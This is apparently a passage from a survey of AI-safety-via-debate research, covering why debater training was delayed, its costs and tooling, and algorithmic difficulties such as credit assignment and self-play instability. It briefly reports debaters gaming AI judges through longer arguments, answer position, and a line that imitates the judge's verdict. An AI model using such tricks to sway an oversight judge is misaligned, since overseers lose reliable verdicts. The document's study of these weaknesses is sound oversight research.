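In the December 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman explained why the New York University group had started with human debaters. Earlier that year, the best language models were only beginning to be able to answer questions about long stories and "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting" as debaters, so the group worked with student debaters for months instead. Michael and colleagues noted that getting from pilot experiments to final results took nearly a year, and they expected faster progress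 once AI debaters worked.

Anthropic's early attempts with models had also gone badly. According to Radhakrishnan, the models did not engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough for several rounds of argument. The 2023 project avoided the problem by having each debater write a single opening argument without seeing the other side's. So when Anthropic did train debaters, it did not train them to answer an opponent, although exposing an opponent's mistakes is central to the original proposal.

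Judges were a problem too. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal as a judge and Claude 2.1 only slightly, with no clear benefit for GPT-3.5. They tried weaker judges repeatedly without success, and advised other researchers to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo. But Kenton and colleagues later found that debate helped GPT-3.5 when they hid an article from it, so whether debate helps a judge seems to depend on the setup as well as the model.

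A weak judge does more damage in training than in an evaluation, because its verdicts become the reward. Suppose a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and the judge picks the correct side with probability p. Over many debates, the debater on the correct side then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A judge who is right 76% of the time picks the true answer 52 percentage points more often than the false one. If the judge is right only 52% of the time, the gap is 4 points, and the debater's reward hardly depends on whether its answer is true. The debater can still learn from whatever else sways the judge. Khan and colleagues found that longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings and that some judges favoured an answer because of its position. They limited the number of words and had every debate judged twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Without such precautions, training could easily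 have taught the debaters to write more.

Tasks with a capability gap were especially difficult because they need a judge that is clearly weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. In early 2024, a judge like GPT-3.5 seemed too weak, while GPT-4 was about as capable as the best debaters available. A commenter raised this problem in the forum discussion, and a member of Khan's team agreed that GPT-4-class models seemed to be the minimum for a judge. The team member suggested waiting for GPT-5 and using GPT-4 as its judge. If debate still did not help on tasks where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, the team member would count that as evidence against debate.

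Bowman also said that the models of 2023 were not good enough to debate GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 with web search scored 39%. In a later online exchange, a researcher who had helped develop a different training method at Google DeepMind wrote that debate did not work yet and that model capability might be the only bottleneck. The researcher compared debate to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which did not work well until models had improved enough, in about 2024. The same researcher thought it more likely than not that the team would get decent results with language models by the end of that year, though perhaps only on a toy problem.

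### Strong models behind APIs, weaker models with open weights

For researchers outside the large AI companies, the models that could debate and judge well were available mainly through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user send prompts and receive text but keeps the weights on the provider's servers. These researchers could download and train some other models, but those were weaker.

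The acknowledgements show that the academic studies relied on APIs for their best debaters. Michael and colleagues thanked OpenAI for API credits and for access to a version of GPT-4 that could process 32,000 tokens at once, enough for a whole story. Khan and colleagues thanked OpenAI's academic access programme and Anthropic's research access programme. Neither acknowledgement shows that the researchers wanted to train GPT-4 or Claude and could not.

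API users could change a model's weights only through whatever fine-tuning service the provider offered. By early 2024, Khan and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo for debate, but it could not debate convincingly or follow complicated prompts. They hoped someone would do the same with GPT-4-Turbo. Later that year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo through OpenAI's service, but used it as the judge.

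These were cases of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Researchers could have used it for a crude form of debate training by repeatedly collecting winning speeches and fine-tuning on them, but it did not let them use each verdict as a reward for the debater. OpenAI added fine-tuning on preference pairs in December 2024 and reinforcement fine-tuning for one of its reasoning models in 2025, too late for the main studies of 2023 and 2024.

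Researchers were also limited by the models available to them. Providers had trained their public models to be honest as well as helpful, and these models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer to a general-knowledge or mathematics question. Prompting did not fix this. Khan and colleagues also tried GPT-4 without that training, but it struggled to follow instructions. They wanted a model trained to be helpful but not specifically honest, and wrote that no major lab offered one to outsiders.

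The 2024 training study shows a partial way around the dilemma. Only the debater's weights have to change, so the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and rented access to a strong judge model. The standard Llama 3 could read about 8,000 tokens, but some stories ran to more than 10,000, so they started from a version whose context window another company had extended. They then trained it to imitate transcripts of human debaters from Michael and colleagues and of GPT-4 from Khan and colleagues. They trained the judge on human verdicts from the same two projects. The training study therefore needed material from the earlier inference-only studies, which is a stronger reason for doing those studies first than any the researchers gave at the time.

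Lack of access to weights cannot explain the choices made inside the AI companies. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 2 to debate in 2023. Kenton and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and used their employer's Gemini models, but did not train them for the 2024 study. They could not get token probabilities from Gemini Pro 1.5 when it acted as a debater, but the reasons they gave were about the order in which to do the work. Khan and colleagues' paper is a mixed case because its lead author was at University College London, but several co-authors worked at Anthropic, including Radhakrishnan, who trained debaters there at about the same time.

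### What prompting made possible

Prompting also let Khan and colleagues compare five models from three developers on equal terms, because switching debaters meant little more than calling a different model. Training each model would have been a separate project.

Prompting also let researchers find and correct mistakes quickly. By reading transcripts and judging debates themselves, Khan and colleagues noticed debaters repeating quotations or ignoring their opponents, and could then rewrite the prompt and try again. After one small change to the consultant's instructions, they found concessions on another 3% of all questions. Some changes that worked for Claude models did not work for GPT models.

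Even without training, the experiments were large enough that the team reduced the number of matches. A full tournament among 20 debaters would have needed 190 pairings. The researchers instead gave each debater four matches against opponents of similar strength, for a total of 40. Kenton and colleagues used language models instead of human judges partly to save money and time.

Other people could repeat the work cheaply. For a course project, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran Khan and colleagues' published code with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. This cost about $60 and took about four hours. The judge answered 33 of 40 questions correctly after a debate and 16 of 40 without help. It did at least as well as the judge in the original paper, even though Fleming used no best-of-N selection, but 40 questions are too few for a close comparison. Fleming had first planned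 to use a Llama model with no fine-tuning but could not get the modified code to work in time. This was one student's project, but it shows that rerunning a debate through an API was much easier than setting one up with an open model, even without training.

### Whether training came late

The researchers' plans leave little doubt that they saw inference-only work as preparation.

| Source | Year | What they planned or recommended next |
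|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | Train an AI judge on human verdicts, then train debaters through self-play |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | 2023 | Train on more tasks, add human judges, test debate against scheming models |
| Bowman | 2023 | Test whether trained judges can handle unfamiliar subjects; debate harder science questions |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | Fine-tune models through debate |
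| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | Train debaters and consultants on the judge's verdicts |

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote that the debaters' arguments seemed quite good and that the weak point was the judging. They planned to train model judges to imitate human judges better before trying to fine-tune the debaters. They also expected theoretical work in progress to influence which debate protocols they tested. Both were sensible reasons to wait a little longer, but researchers can nearly always find something else to improve before an expensive run.

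The best evidence that earlier training would have taught researchers little comes from Anthropic, where Radhakrishnan did train early. The debaters learned to win more often, but their strength did not strongly affect the judge's accuracy. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited ability was a more likely cause than a flaw in debate. A reader could reasonably have blamed debate instead, and the experiment could not settle the question. Michael and colleagues also warned that if researchers train only models that already lean towards honesty, the dishonest side may stay artificially weak, and the honest side then never learns to answer the strategies a more capable liar would find.

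The 2024 training study is the main evidence against the argument that researchers had to wait for much stronger debaters before training could show anything. Debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points even though the debater was a small open model. The gain was on the hidden-story task, so it does not show that small models would have been useful debaters in mathematics or science.

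Some lessons also come only from training. Michael and colleagues thought that searching for dishonest strategies that defeat debate might be practical only with AI systems that debate well, and called this "all the more reason to start trying to build AI debaters". The Google DeepMind researcher who blamed model capability also expected debate training to depend on many fiddly design decisions, and described working through them as expensive and hard because several agents learn at once. If that is right, researchers who wait for better models will still have to work through those decisions later.

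Another participant in that exchange doubted that safety researchers needed to hurry. This person guessed, with low confidence, that if debate improved the feedback that models learn from, companies would adopt it anyway to improve their products. The Google DeepMind researcher tentatively disagreed, because the benefits might appear only after a lot of costly tuning.

It was reasonable for academic groups to wait to train debaters in 2023, because they had weak open models, limited fine-tuning services and barely adequate judges. By late 2024 the case for waiting was much weaker on hidden-text tasks, since a university group had trained debaters on one. On tasks with a capability gap, the shortage of suitable model pairs remained an obstacle for longer. It is harder to say whether the delay was reasonable at the companies, which had better models and could change the weights.

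AI companies also do not publish all of their debate research. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team, which works on scalable oversight, was putting most of its effort into debate experiments it had not yet published. Anthropic's failed early attempts are public only because Radhakrishnan mentioned them in passing, without dates or numbers. A count of published studies can therefore show that most did not train debaters, but not how often researchers tried to. If failed runs were less likely to be published than successful ones, the published record also makes debate training look easier than it was.

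## What a training run cost and which tools existed

Researchers who put off debate training often called it expensive. By 2026 the computing for a small training run cost only a few hundred dollars, but that price depended on models and services that did not exist when the main inference-only studies began. In 2024 an outside group also had to write much of the software itself.

### The arithmetic of one run

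In 2026 a small research team trained debaters on competition mathematics problems and published its cost estimate. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The team trained them on Tinker, a hosted service that charges by the token.

In each debate, the proposer wrote private reasoning, a solution and a rebuttal, and the critic wrote private reasoning, a critique and a final response. The estimate assumes that each of these six pieces runs to its limit of 768 tokens, which gives about 4,500 generated tokens per debate. Before writing each piece, the model reads its instructions and, on average, two earlier pieces, which is about 1,750 tokens each time, or 10,000 per debate. The weight update then processes what each debater read and wrote, which adds about 3,500 tokens for the proposer and 4,200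 for the critic.

One training step used 64 questions with 8 debates on each, so 512 debates.

| Kind of token | Per debate | Per step | Price per million | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10,000 | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Generated | 4,500 | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Trained | 8,000 | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The sum is $2.64 per step, which the team rounded to about $2.50. A run of 100 steps costs about $250. Comparing four configurations, with three runs of each, takes twelve runs and costs about $3,000.

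The training run uses eight debates per question because the algorithm compares each debater's reward with the average for the same role on the same question. The team forgot to include them in its first estimates, which were about ten times too low. The corrected figure covers only the debaters' tokens, and a real project would also have to pay for judging every debate, testing during training, and failed runs.

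### How the bill grows

Longer speeches raise all three token counts roughly in proportion. The limit of 768 tokens is low for a model that reasons at length, and raising it tenfold would increase the cost nearly tenfold.

Adding speeches raises the cost more than lengthening them, because the input for each new speech includes the earlier ones. Doubling the number of speeches roughly doubles the generated and trained tokens but roughly quadruples the input tokens. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the price list for Tinker, lists a discount on input that the service has recently processed, which would reduce this effect.

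The hidden-story task is also expensive to train on. If both debaters need to see a 10,000-token story, the model reads it six times per debate, and the weight update processes it twice, once for each debater. This adds about 31 million input tokens and 10 million trained tokens to every step. The input tokens cost about $3.70, and so do the trained tokens.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 2026 prices. The mathematics team estimated that using a larger or newer model would cost about ten times as much.

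| Setup | Cost per step | Twelve runs of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated, without rounding | $2.64 | $3,200 |
| Twice as many speeches | $6.50 | $7,800 |
| With a 10,000-token story | $10 | $12,000 |
| With a model ten times as expensive | $26 | $32,000 |

These factors multiply. Twelve runs with both the story and the more expensive model would cost about $120,000, excluding the judge. Repeat runs are the easiest expense to cut, and the mathematics team's published training curves came from a single random seed. But training runs vary, so a difference between two single runs may be due to chance.

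### A selection experiment that cost more

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to preview debate training without committing to a reinforcement learning run. It spent about $500 per question, roughly twice what the mathematics team estimated for an entire run.

For every question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each solution, then 20 rebuttals to each critique:

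50 + (50 × 50) + (50 × 50 × 20) = 52,550 calls

The debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, billed at Anthropic's reduced batch price. An open model, acting as judge, scored all the branches in about half an hour on one high-end graphics processor, which cost about $3. At $500 each, the 28 questions in the main experiments would cost about $14,000.

Rebuttals account for 95% of the calls. If all calls cost the same, the experiment without them would cost about $24 per question. With 20 further replies to each rebuttal, it would need more than a million calls and cost about $10,000. Arcadia Alignment acknowledged this exponential growth as a limitation. Training avoids this growth because each rollout follows one path through the debate instead of every branch.

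Selection does not necessarily cost more than training. Arcadia's researchers used Sonnet 4.6, a frontier model that cost about one cent per call, while each text in the mathematics run cost less than a tenth of a cent, including the weight updates. If they had used the open model, with texts as long as those in the mathematics run, the 52,550 calls for each question would have cost about $23, and all 28 questions about $650. That is more than the cost of one training run but much less than the cost of twelve.

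Training produces a model that can answer new questions, while selection produces only a set of scored arguments about the original ones. Researchers can reuse that set, though. Arcadia Alignment used a single pool of samples to calculate what would happen under weak or strong selection of the proposer, the critic or both. A team would have to pay for several training runs to make the same comparison.

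Prompting was cheap in its simplest form, and Fleming's replication cost only $60. But the large inference-only studies cost much more. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls in 2024, which would have cost $5,000 even at a tenth of a cent per call. That is more than the cost of the twelve training runs at 2026 prices.

The price of computing is a weak explanation for why researchers did not train a small debater once, but a better one for why they did not train a frontier model or compare many designs. With training, more of the money also has to be spent up front, because the software has to work before there are any results.

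The 2026 prices can't be applied to 2023 either. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is cheap to run because it uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, came out in 2025. The mathematics estimate also leaves out salaries. A group without a working training system could easily have spent more on the months of work needed to build one than on computing.

### What an outside group had to build in 2024

In an update from early 2024, New York University's Alignment Research Group described experiments with two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The group stored the models' weights at 4 bits each so that a model would fit on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Mixtral's roughly 47 billion parameters take up about 93 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on the largest A100. At 4 bits they take up about 23 gigabytes.

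Hardware limits also ruled out updating all the weights. The group instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small correction to it. If W is a weight matrix, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices and only their entries change. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With adapters of rank 128, the size used in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, it adjusts about 1 million. This saves memory because the training software has to keep several extra values for every number it adjusts.

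The open models were poor debaters at first. They used up their word limits before reaching the point and opened with phrases such as "Good morning, judge". NYU's Alignment Research Group corrected much of this by fine-tuning them on 102 transcripts of human debates.

Finding a judge was harder. Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 made too many errors. GPT-4-Turbo was better, but its stated confidence was unreliable, and simple tricks could mislead it. Its error rate rose by 10 percentage points when the debater on the wrong side ended its speech with a line that imitated the judge's verdict. Fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo removed this weakness, but every verdict used in training still required a paid request to OpenAI.

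By September 2024 the project had moved to the smaller Llama 3, but memory was still tight. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the GPU could handle only two examples at a time, and the software added up the gradients from eight of these pairs before each update.

The researchers chose DPO over more common reinforcement learning algorithms because it was easier to implement and tune. They still had to write code that produced suitable comparisons. In each debate, one side wrote two versions of its opening speech. The debate then split in two, and in each branch the same side wrote two versions of its second speech. This gave four complete transcripts for the judge and three pairs of speeches to compare. One iteration covered both sides of 1,252 questions, so it produced 7,512 pairs and required about 10,000 verdicts. Two iterations produced about 20,000 complete transcripts, many of which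 shared speeches. The 100-step run priced in 2026 would produce 51,200 transcripts.

The university's computing centre and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, supported the project in kind, and OpenAI gave it API credits. The group released its code and said it wanted to help researchers outside the major AI companies. A later team could start from working software but would still need the hardware and access to a strong judge.

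### When open tools caught up

In most reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes one response to a prompt, a program scores the response, and the software updates the weights. For debate, the software also has to pass speeches between two roles, reward each role only for its own words, and run a judge model alongside the debaters.

A developer at Agent-lightning, an open project for training AI agents, complained that nearly every trainer that collected data live had built the collection process deep into its own code. This made the process hard to change, so a researcher could not simply add an opponent.

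Open code for adversarial self-play was available by the middle of 2025. *SPIRAL* (Liu et al., 2025), first posted on 30 June, trained language models by having them play multi-turn zero-sum games against themselves. Updates used fresh games from the current model, as in the original debate proposal. Unstable Baselines, an open library for training models on text games, also supports multi-turn, multi-agent self-play. But the rules of such games determine the winner, so anyone adapting these tools to debate still had to add a judge model and guard against its mistakes.

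Hosted training followed in the autumn. Thinking Machines announced Tinker and opened it as a private beta on 1 October 2025, according to Crouse (2025), *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. A user writes the training procedure on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines runs it on its own machines. The two main commands generate text and compute the changes to the weights. Tinker also uses low-rank adapters, which lets several customers' runs share the same hardware and lowers the price.

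Users control the training procedure in Tinker, so Tinker could support debate without a feature designed for it. According to Thinking Machines, a group at Berkeley used Tinker before its launch for experiments with several agents and several turns. The *Tinker Cookbook*, a public collection of example programs, includes one in which a model trains against itself or other models.

Earlier services had been less flexible. VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here* quotes Tyler Griggs, a doctoral student at Berkeley, as saying that many reinforcement learning services "don't let you replace training logic". It also reports that Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would probably not have pursued a reinforcement learning project without Tinker, because spreading training over several machines had always been a barrier. His comment is direct evidence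 that missing tools could stop a safety researcher from training a model, although it appeared in coverage of a product launch and his project was about controlling untrusted AI systems, not debate.

Some open systems supported only single-agent training at first and added multi-agent training later. Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL* announced one such extension, which lets users program how agents interact and choose which of them learn. Its examples include self-play.

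The mathematics team's run on Tinker fits this history well. Tinker gave outside researchers a convenient way to train debaters in late 2025, and this small team published its results in 2026. But open models also improved a great deal over the same period, so it is unclear from the timing how much of the delay was due to tools.

### Cooperative systems came sooner

Other researchers were training models to discuss problems with each other by late 2024, before these tools appeared. *ACC-Debate* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trained an actor to answer questions and a critic to help the actor improve its answers. The two cooperate, and there is no judge to persuade.

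To produce training examples, the researchers prompted the models to continue a discussion normally, towards the correct answer, and towards a wrong one. They estimated each continuation's chance of ending in the correct answer. If steering towards the correct answer raised that chance by more than a set threshold, they used the steered response as the preferred example and the normal one as the rejected example. If steering towards a wrong answer lowered the chance enough, they preferred the normal response to the steered one. They then trained the critic and the actor in turn with DPO.

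The method worked with models of 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two untrained copies of Llama 3 reached 81% accuracy after discussion, and the trained pair reached 89%. Estornell and colleagues also noticed that untrained critics were too agreeable and that training made them more willing to disagree. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same problem in their early attempts at debate.

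Later cooperative systems used online reinforcement learning. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did so without multi-agent software. Its method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, samples several solutions to a mathematics problem, puts two of them into a new prompt and asks the same model for a final answer. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Training software can handle this as an ordinary prompt with one response, so the researchers could use verl, an existing open library. They chose to train a single model partly because training a group of agents costs more.

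In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained three generators and collected their answers, then trained three critics to improve on those answers. A critic received a larger reward for being right when most of the generators were wrong.

All three systems based their rewards on known correct answers, although debate is meant for questions that have no answer key. Estornell and colleagues acknowledged that their method depends on being able to establish the right answer easily. Having a key removes much of the engineering that debate requires, because a short program can check answers against it with almost no computation.

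The cooperative systems therefore weaken the claim that researchers lacked the tools to train debaters, but they do not refute it. They show that a group with modest hardware could train two interacting models in 2024 by generating conversations first and updating the weights afterwards. The New York University group did the same that year for debate, which also required a judge. A researcher could also have trained one debater against a fixed opponent with single-agent software by putting the opponent's speech into the prompt. But until 2025, most outside groups would have had to write their own software to train both sides at once online.

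## Why adversarial multi-turn training is difficult

Even with suitable software, training debaters is harder than training a model to answer questions on its own. The judge gives a single verdict after several speeches, so the training algorithm has to estimate how much each speech contributed to it. Each debater's opponent also changes during training. Researchers have found workable remedies for most of these problems, and some expected problems have not yet appeared in debate training.

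### One verdict for several speeches

Most online reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient. Let π(y | s) be the probability that the model produces speech y when the transcript so far is s. After a debate, the algorithm changes the model's weights in the direction

Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to change the weights to make speech yₜ more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, determines how far the weights move and whether the change makes the speech more or less likely. In the simplest version, the advantage is the debater's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward in comparable debates.

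The training loss has to leave out the opponent's speeches. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a similar bug in which a model that uses software tools learns to imitate a tool because the tool's output is included in the loss. A debater trained with the same bug would learn to write its opponent's speeches.

Suppose Bob has two speeches to convince the judge that 1,001 is not prime, and his reward is the judge's final confidence in his side. He can open by saying that 7 divides 1,001, or by saying only that it looks composite. Each opening has two possible follow-ups.

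| Opening | Follow-up | Reward | Advantage if both speeches share credit | Advantage of the follow-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 divides it | Works out 7 × 143 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 7 divides it | Repeats the claim | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Looks composite | Suggests trying 11 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Looks composite | Repeats the claim | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The first opening is better because it leads to an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the second. If the algorithm subtracts the overall average of 0.5 and credits both speeches equally, it penalises the better opening in the second row because a weak speech followed it. In the last column, the algorithm avoids this by comparing each follow-up only with the other follow-up to the same opening.

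Shared credit is correct on average, but a training run includes only a few samples of each speech. If Bob tries each opening once with a random follow-up, there is a one in four chance that he earns 0.4 with the better opening and 0.5 with the worse one, and the update then favours the worse opening. *TSR* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that completes three steps perfectly, fails to click the final button and gets no reward for any of them.

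A bad early move can also make it hard to tell which later moves are good. If Bob opens by wrongly conceding that 1,001 is prime, all his follow-ups may earn close to zero reward, so the algorithm learns little about which of them was best.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, gives the same credit to every word the model wrote in a rollout. It samples several rollouts for the same question, then calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identified this uniform credit as a source of error in tasks with several turns. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward. If Bob loses all eight debates in a group by the same margin, every advantage is zero.

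One alternative is to train a second network, often called a value model, to predict the final reward from the transcript so far. The advantage of a speech is then the change in the prediction. In the example, the prediction starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6 after the better opening, and the final reward is 0.8. The opening's advantage is +0.1 and the follow-up's is +0.2.

Li and colleagues had the value model make one prediction per turn instead of one per word, and found this more stable than GRPO on a shopping task and a box-pushing puzzle. In a debate, though, that model would have to keep relearning its predictions, because the value of an opening depends on how the current opponent would answer it.

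A developer could also reward each speech separately, but would then have to decide how much each speech is worth. *What Broke & Why* reports a drop of 14 percentage points from naive per-turn rewards.

### Branching debates and graded preferences

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* handled credit assignment by building small trees of debates. One side wrote two openings and then two second speeches for each opening, and the judge scored the four finished transcripts. Each second speech received the score of its own transcript, and each opening received the average score of the two transcripts that contained it.

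The researchers then trained on pairs of speeches with a modified form of DPO. Standard DPO records only which of two speeches was better. Their version also used the size of the difference. For speeches y₀ and y₁ with scores r(y₀) and r(y₁), the target preference is

P = σ(γ[r(y₀) − r(y₁)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability and γ = 7 for debate. The model's own preference is

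P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

Here π_θ is the model during training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training, and all the probabilities depend on the transcript so far. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. The loss is

L = H(P, P_θ) − απ_θ(y_w)

The cross-entropy H(P, P_θ) is smallest when the model's preference matches the target. The second term, with α = 0.005, is meant to make the higher-scoring speech y_w more likely. The paper prints a plus sign before this term, but it should be a minus sign because training minimises the loss.

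In Bob's tree, the openings differ by 0.2, which gives a target preference of 80% for the better one. The first pair of follow-ups differs by 0.4, giving 94%, and the second by 0.2, giving 80%. Standard DPO would set all three targets to 100%, so the model would learn as much from a near tie as from a decisive difference. In trial runs, three ways of using the judge's confidence all produced stronger debaters than standard DPO. The simplest, which used the confidence directly as the score, narrowly beat the other two.

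This method also keeps the opponent fixed while the weights change. The researchers collected debates from the current model before training on the stored pairs. For the second round, they collected new debates, added them to the old ones and restarted training from the model that had only imitated transcripts. Besides the outdated comparisons that come with any offline method, the main disadvantage is that the tree doubles with every turn, from 4 transcripts for two turns to what would be 32 for five.

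### Fixing a prefix and resampling one speech

Kenton and colleagues avoided the growing tree in 2026 by testing only one speech at a time, a method they call "prefix-then-diverge":

1. For each question, pick one turn of the debate at random.
2. Generate the earlier speeches once. These form a fixed prefix.
3. At the chosen turn, sample several different speeches from the current model.
4. Continue each version to the end, generating any later speeches once.
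5. Have the judge score every version.
6. Update the model only on the speeches from the chosen turn.

Using a fixed prefix is especially useful for training a critic, because all the critics then critique the same solution, and differences in reward come from the critiques and the judge. If the algorithm instead ran eight complete debates on a question, the critics would face eight different solutions, some right and some wrong. A critic that happened to face a wrong solution would have an easier task, and its high reward might have little to do with its critique.

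The method helps less with early speeches. If the chosen turn is Bob's opening, each version has only one continuation, so a weak follow-up can still make a good opening look bad. Branching averages over two continuations, which is better but still noisy. Choosing the turn at random also divides the training between speeches, so in the format with one solution and one critique, only about half the data trains the model to solve problems.

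*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained models to predict how software environments respond. Training collapsed quickly when the researchers expanded each interaction into several samples with a long common prefix. Debate training might collapse in the same way if it uses several turns from each debate. Kenton and colleagues did not report this problem. They took speeches from only one turn of each debate, which may have avoided the overlap, but nobody has tested that explanation.

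### An opponent that keeps changing

The task stays fixed in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in self-play every improvement in one debater changes the task for the other. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it can prevent two learners from converging even when they have perfect information about the game.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins a point if the coins match, and Bob wins it if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time, because an opponent can exploit a player who favors one side.

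If Alice chooses heads with probability p, let x = 2p − 1, so that x is 0 at equilibrium and 1 if she always chooses heads. Let y be the same quantity for Bob. Alice's expected winnings are xy and Bob's are −xy. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, their new positions are

x′ = x + ηy
y′ = y − ηx

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows at every step. The table starts with Alice choosing heads slightly too often and uses η = 0.5.

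| Step | Alice chooses heads | Bob chooses heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 0.200 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 0.224 |
| 2 | 57.5% | 40.0% | 0.250 |
| 3 | 52.5% | 36.3% | 0.280 |
| 4 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 0.313 |

Bob moves towards tails to exploit Alice's habit. Alice follows him, but by the time she has moved, he has gone further. They spiral away from the equilibrium, and by step 16 the formula would take Bob's probability of choosing heads below zero. A smaller step only slows the spiral. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) cites earlier proofs that simultaneous updates of this kind move away from equilibrium in zero-sum games whatever the step size, even if it shrinks over time.

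Bailey and colleagues showed that taking turns stops the spiral from growing. If Bob responds to Alice's new position instead of her old one, the players stay within a bounded region and cycle around the equilibrium without reaching it.

Some methods do converge. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure the gradient there, and then apply it from their starting positions. In the example, the trial step leaves Alice at 60% and takes Bob to 45%. Applying the gradients measured there to their starting positions moves Alice to 57.5% and Bob to 45%, which reduces their distance from equilibrium from 0.200 to 0.180. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that this method and a related one, optimistic gradient descent, both guarantee that the players' latest strategies approach equilibrium. With language models, though, the extragradient method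 would require a second batch of debates for every update.

Gradient methods can converge even when the gradients are estimated. *Newton Optimization on Helmholtz Decomposition for Continuous Games* (2020) tested seven corrected gradient methods on matching pennies, estimating gradients from 300 sampled games, and all seven reached equilibrium. But *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) constructs a version of the game with two players on each side in which the extragradient and optimistic methods almost never converge. Guarantees for simple two-player games may therefore not carry over to more complicated ones. None of the research groups that trained debaters in 2024 or 2026 reported using these methods.

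Matching pennies may also be too pessimistic a model of debate. It has no single best move, whereas debate's supporters hope that a correct, well-explained answer beats every attack. If they are right, the proposer has a stable strategy to learn. Parts of a debate could still resemble matching pennies. For example, if the critic has room to examine only one of two steps, the proposer might hide an error in either, and each would benefit from predicting the other's choice.

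Freezing the opponent would make the task stationary, but the learner can then specialise in that opponent's weaknesses. *SPIRAL* (Liu et al.) trained a model on zero-sum games against a fixed Gemini opponent, and its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. A second model, trained by self-play, stayed between 50% and 52% against a slightly older copy of itself, yet did better than the first on broader tests. A steady win rate in self-play therefore does not mean learning has stopped.

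### Unequal roles and shared weights

Debates are often easier to win from one side. Suppose the proposer earns an average reward of 0.8 and the critic earns 0.2. With a common baseline of 0.5, a proposer who earns 0.6 receives an advantage of +0.1, so the algorithm reinforces a performance that was below average for a proposer. The team that trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026 avoided this by using a separate baseline for each role, which gives the same proposer an advantage of −0.2.

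In theory, a baseline shared across roles does not bias the update, because its effects cancel over enough samples, but eight debates per question are too few for that. If rewards within each role have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 90% of the average squared advantage under the shared baseline reflects which role the model played rather than how well it played. The mathematics team said that separating the roles seemed to help in small tests.

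*SPIRAL* has stronger evidence from zero-sum games such as noughts and crosses and simplified poker, where moving first or second can matter. Liu and colleagues kept a running average reward b for each role in each game. After a game with reward R, they updated the average and calculated the advantage as follows:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R
A = R − b

Without these separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, its score rose from 40% to 47%. This is the closest evidence to debate, because one model played both sides of a zero-sum game. However, the rules of the game decided the winner, so the rewards contained no judge errors.

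Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, found a similar problem in teams of cooperating models. They showed that the typical squared size of an agent's update grows in proportion to

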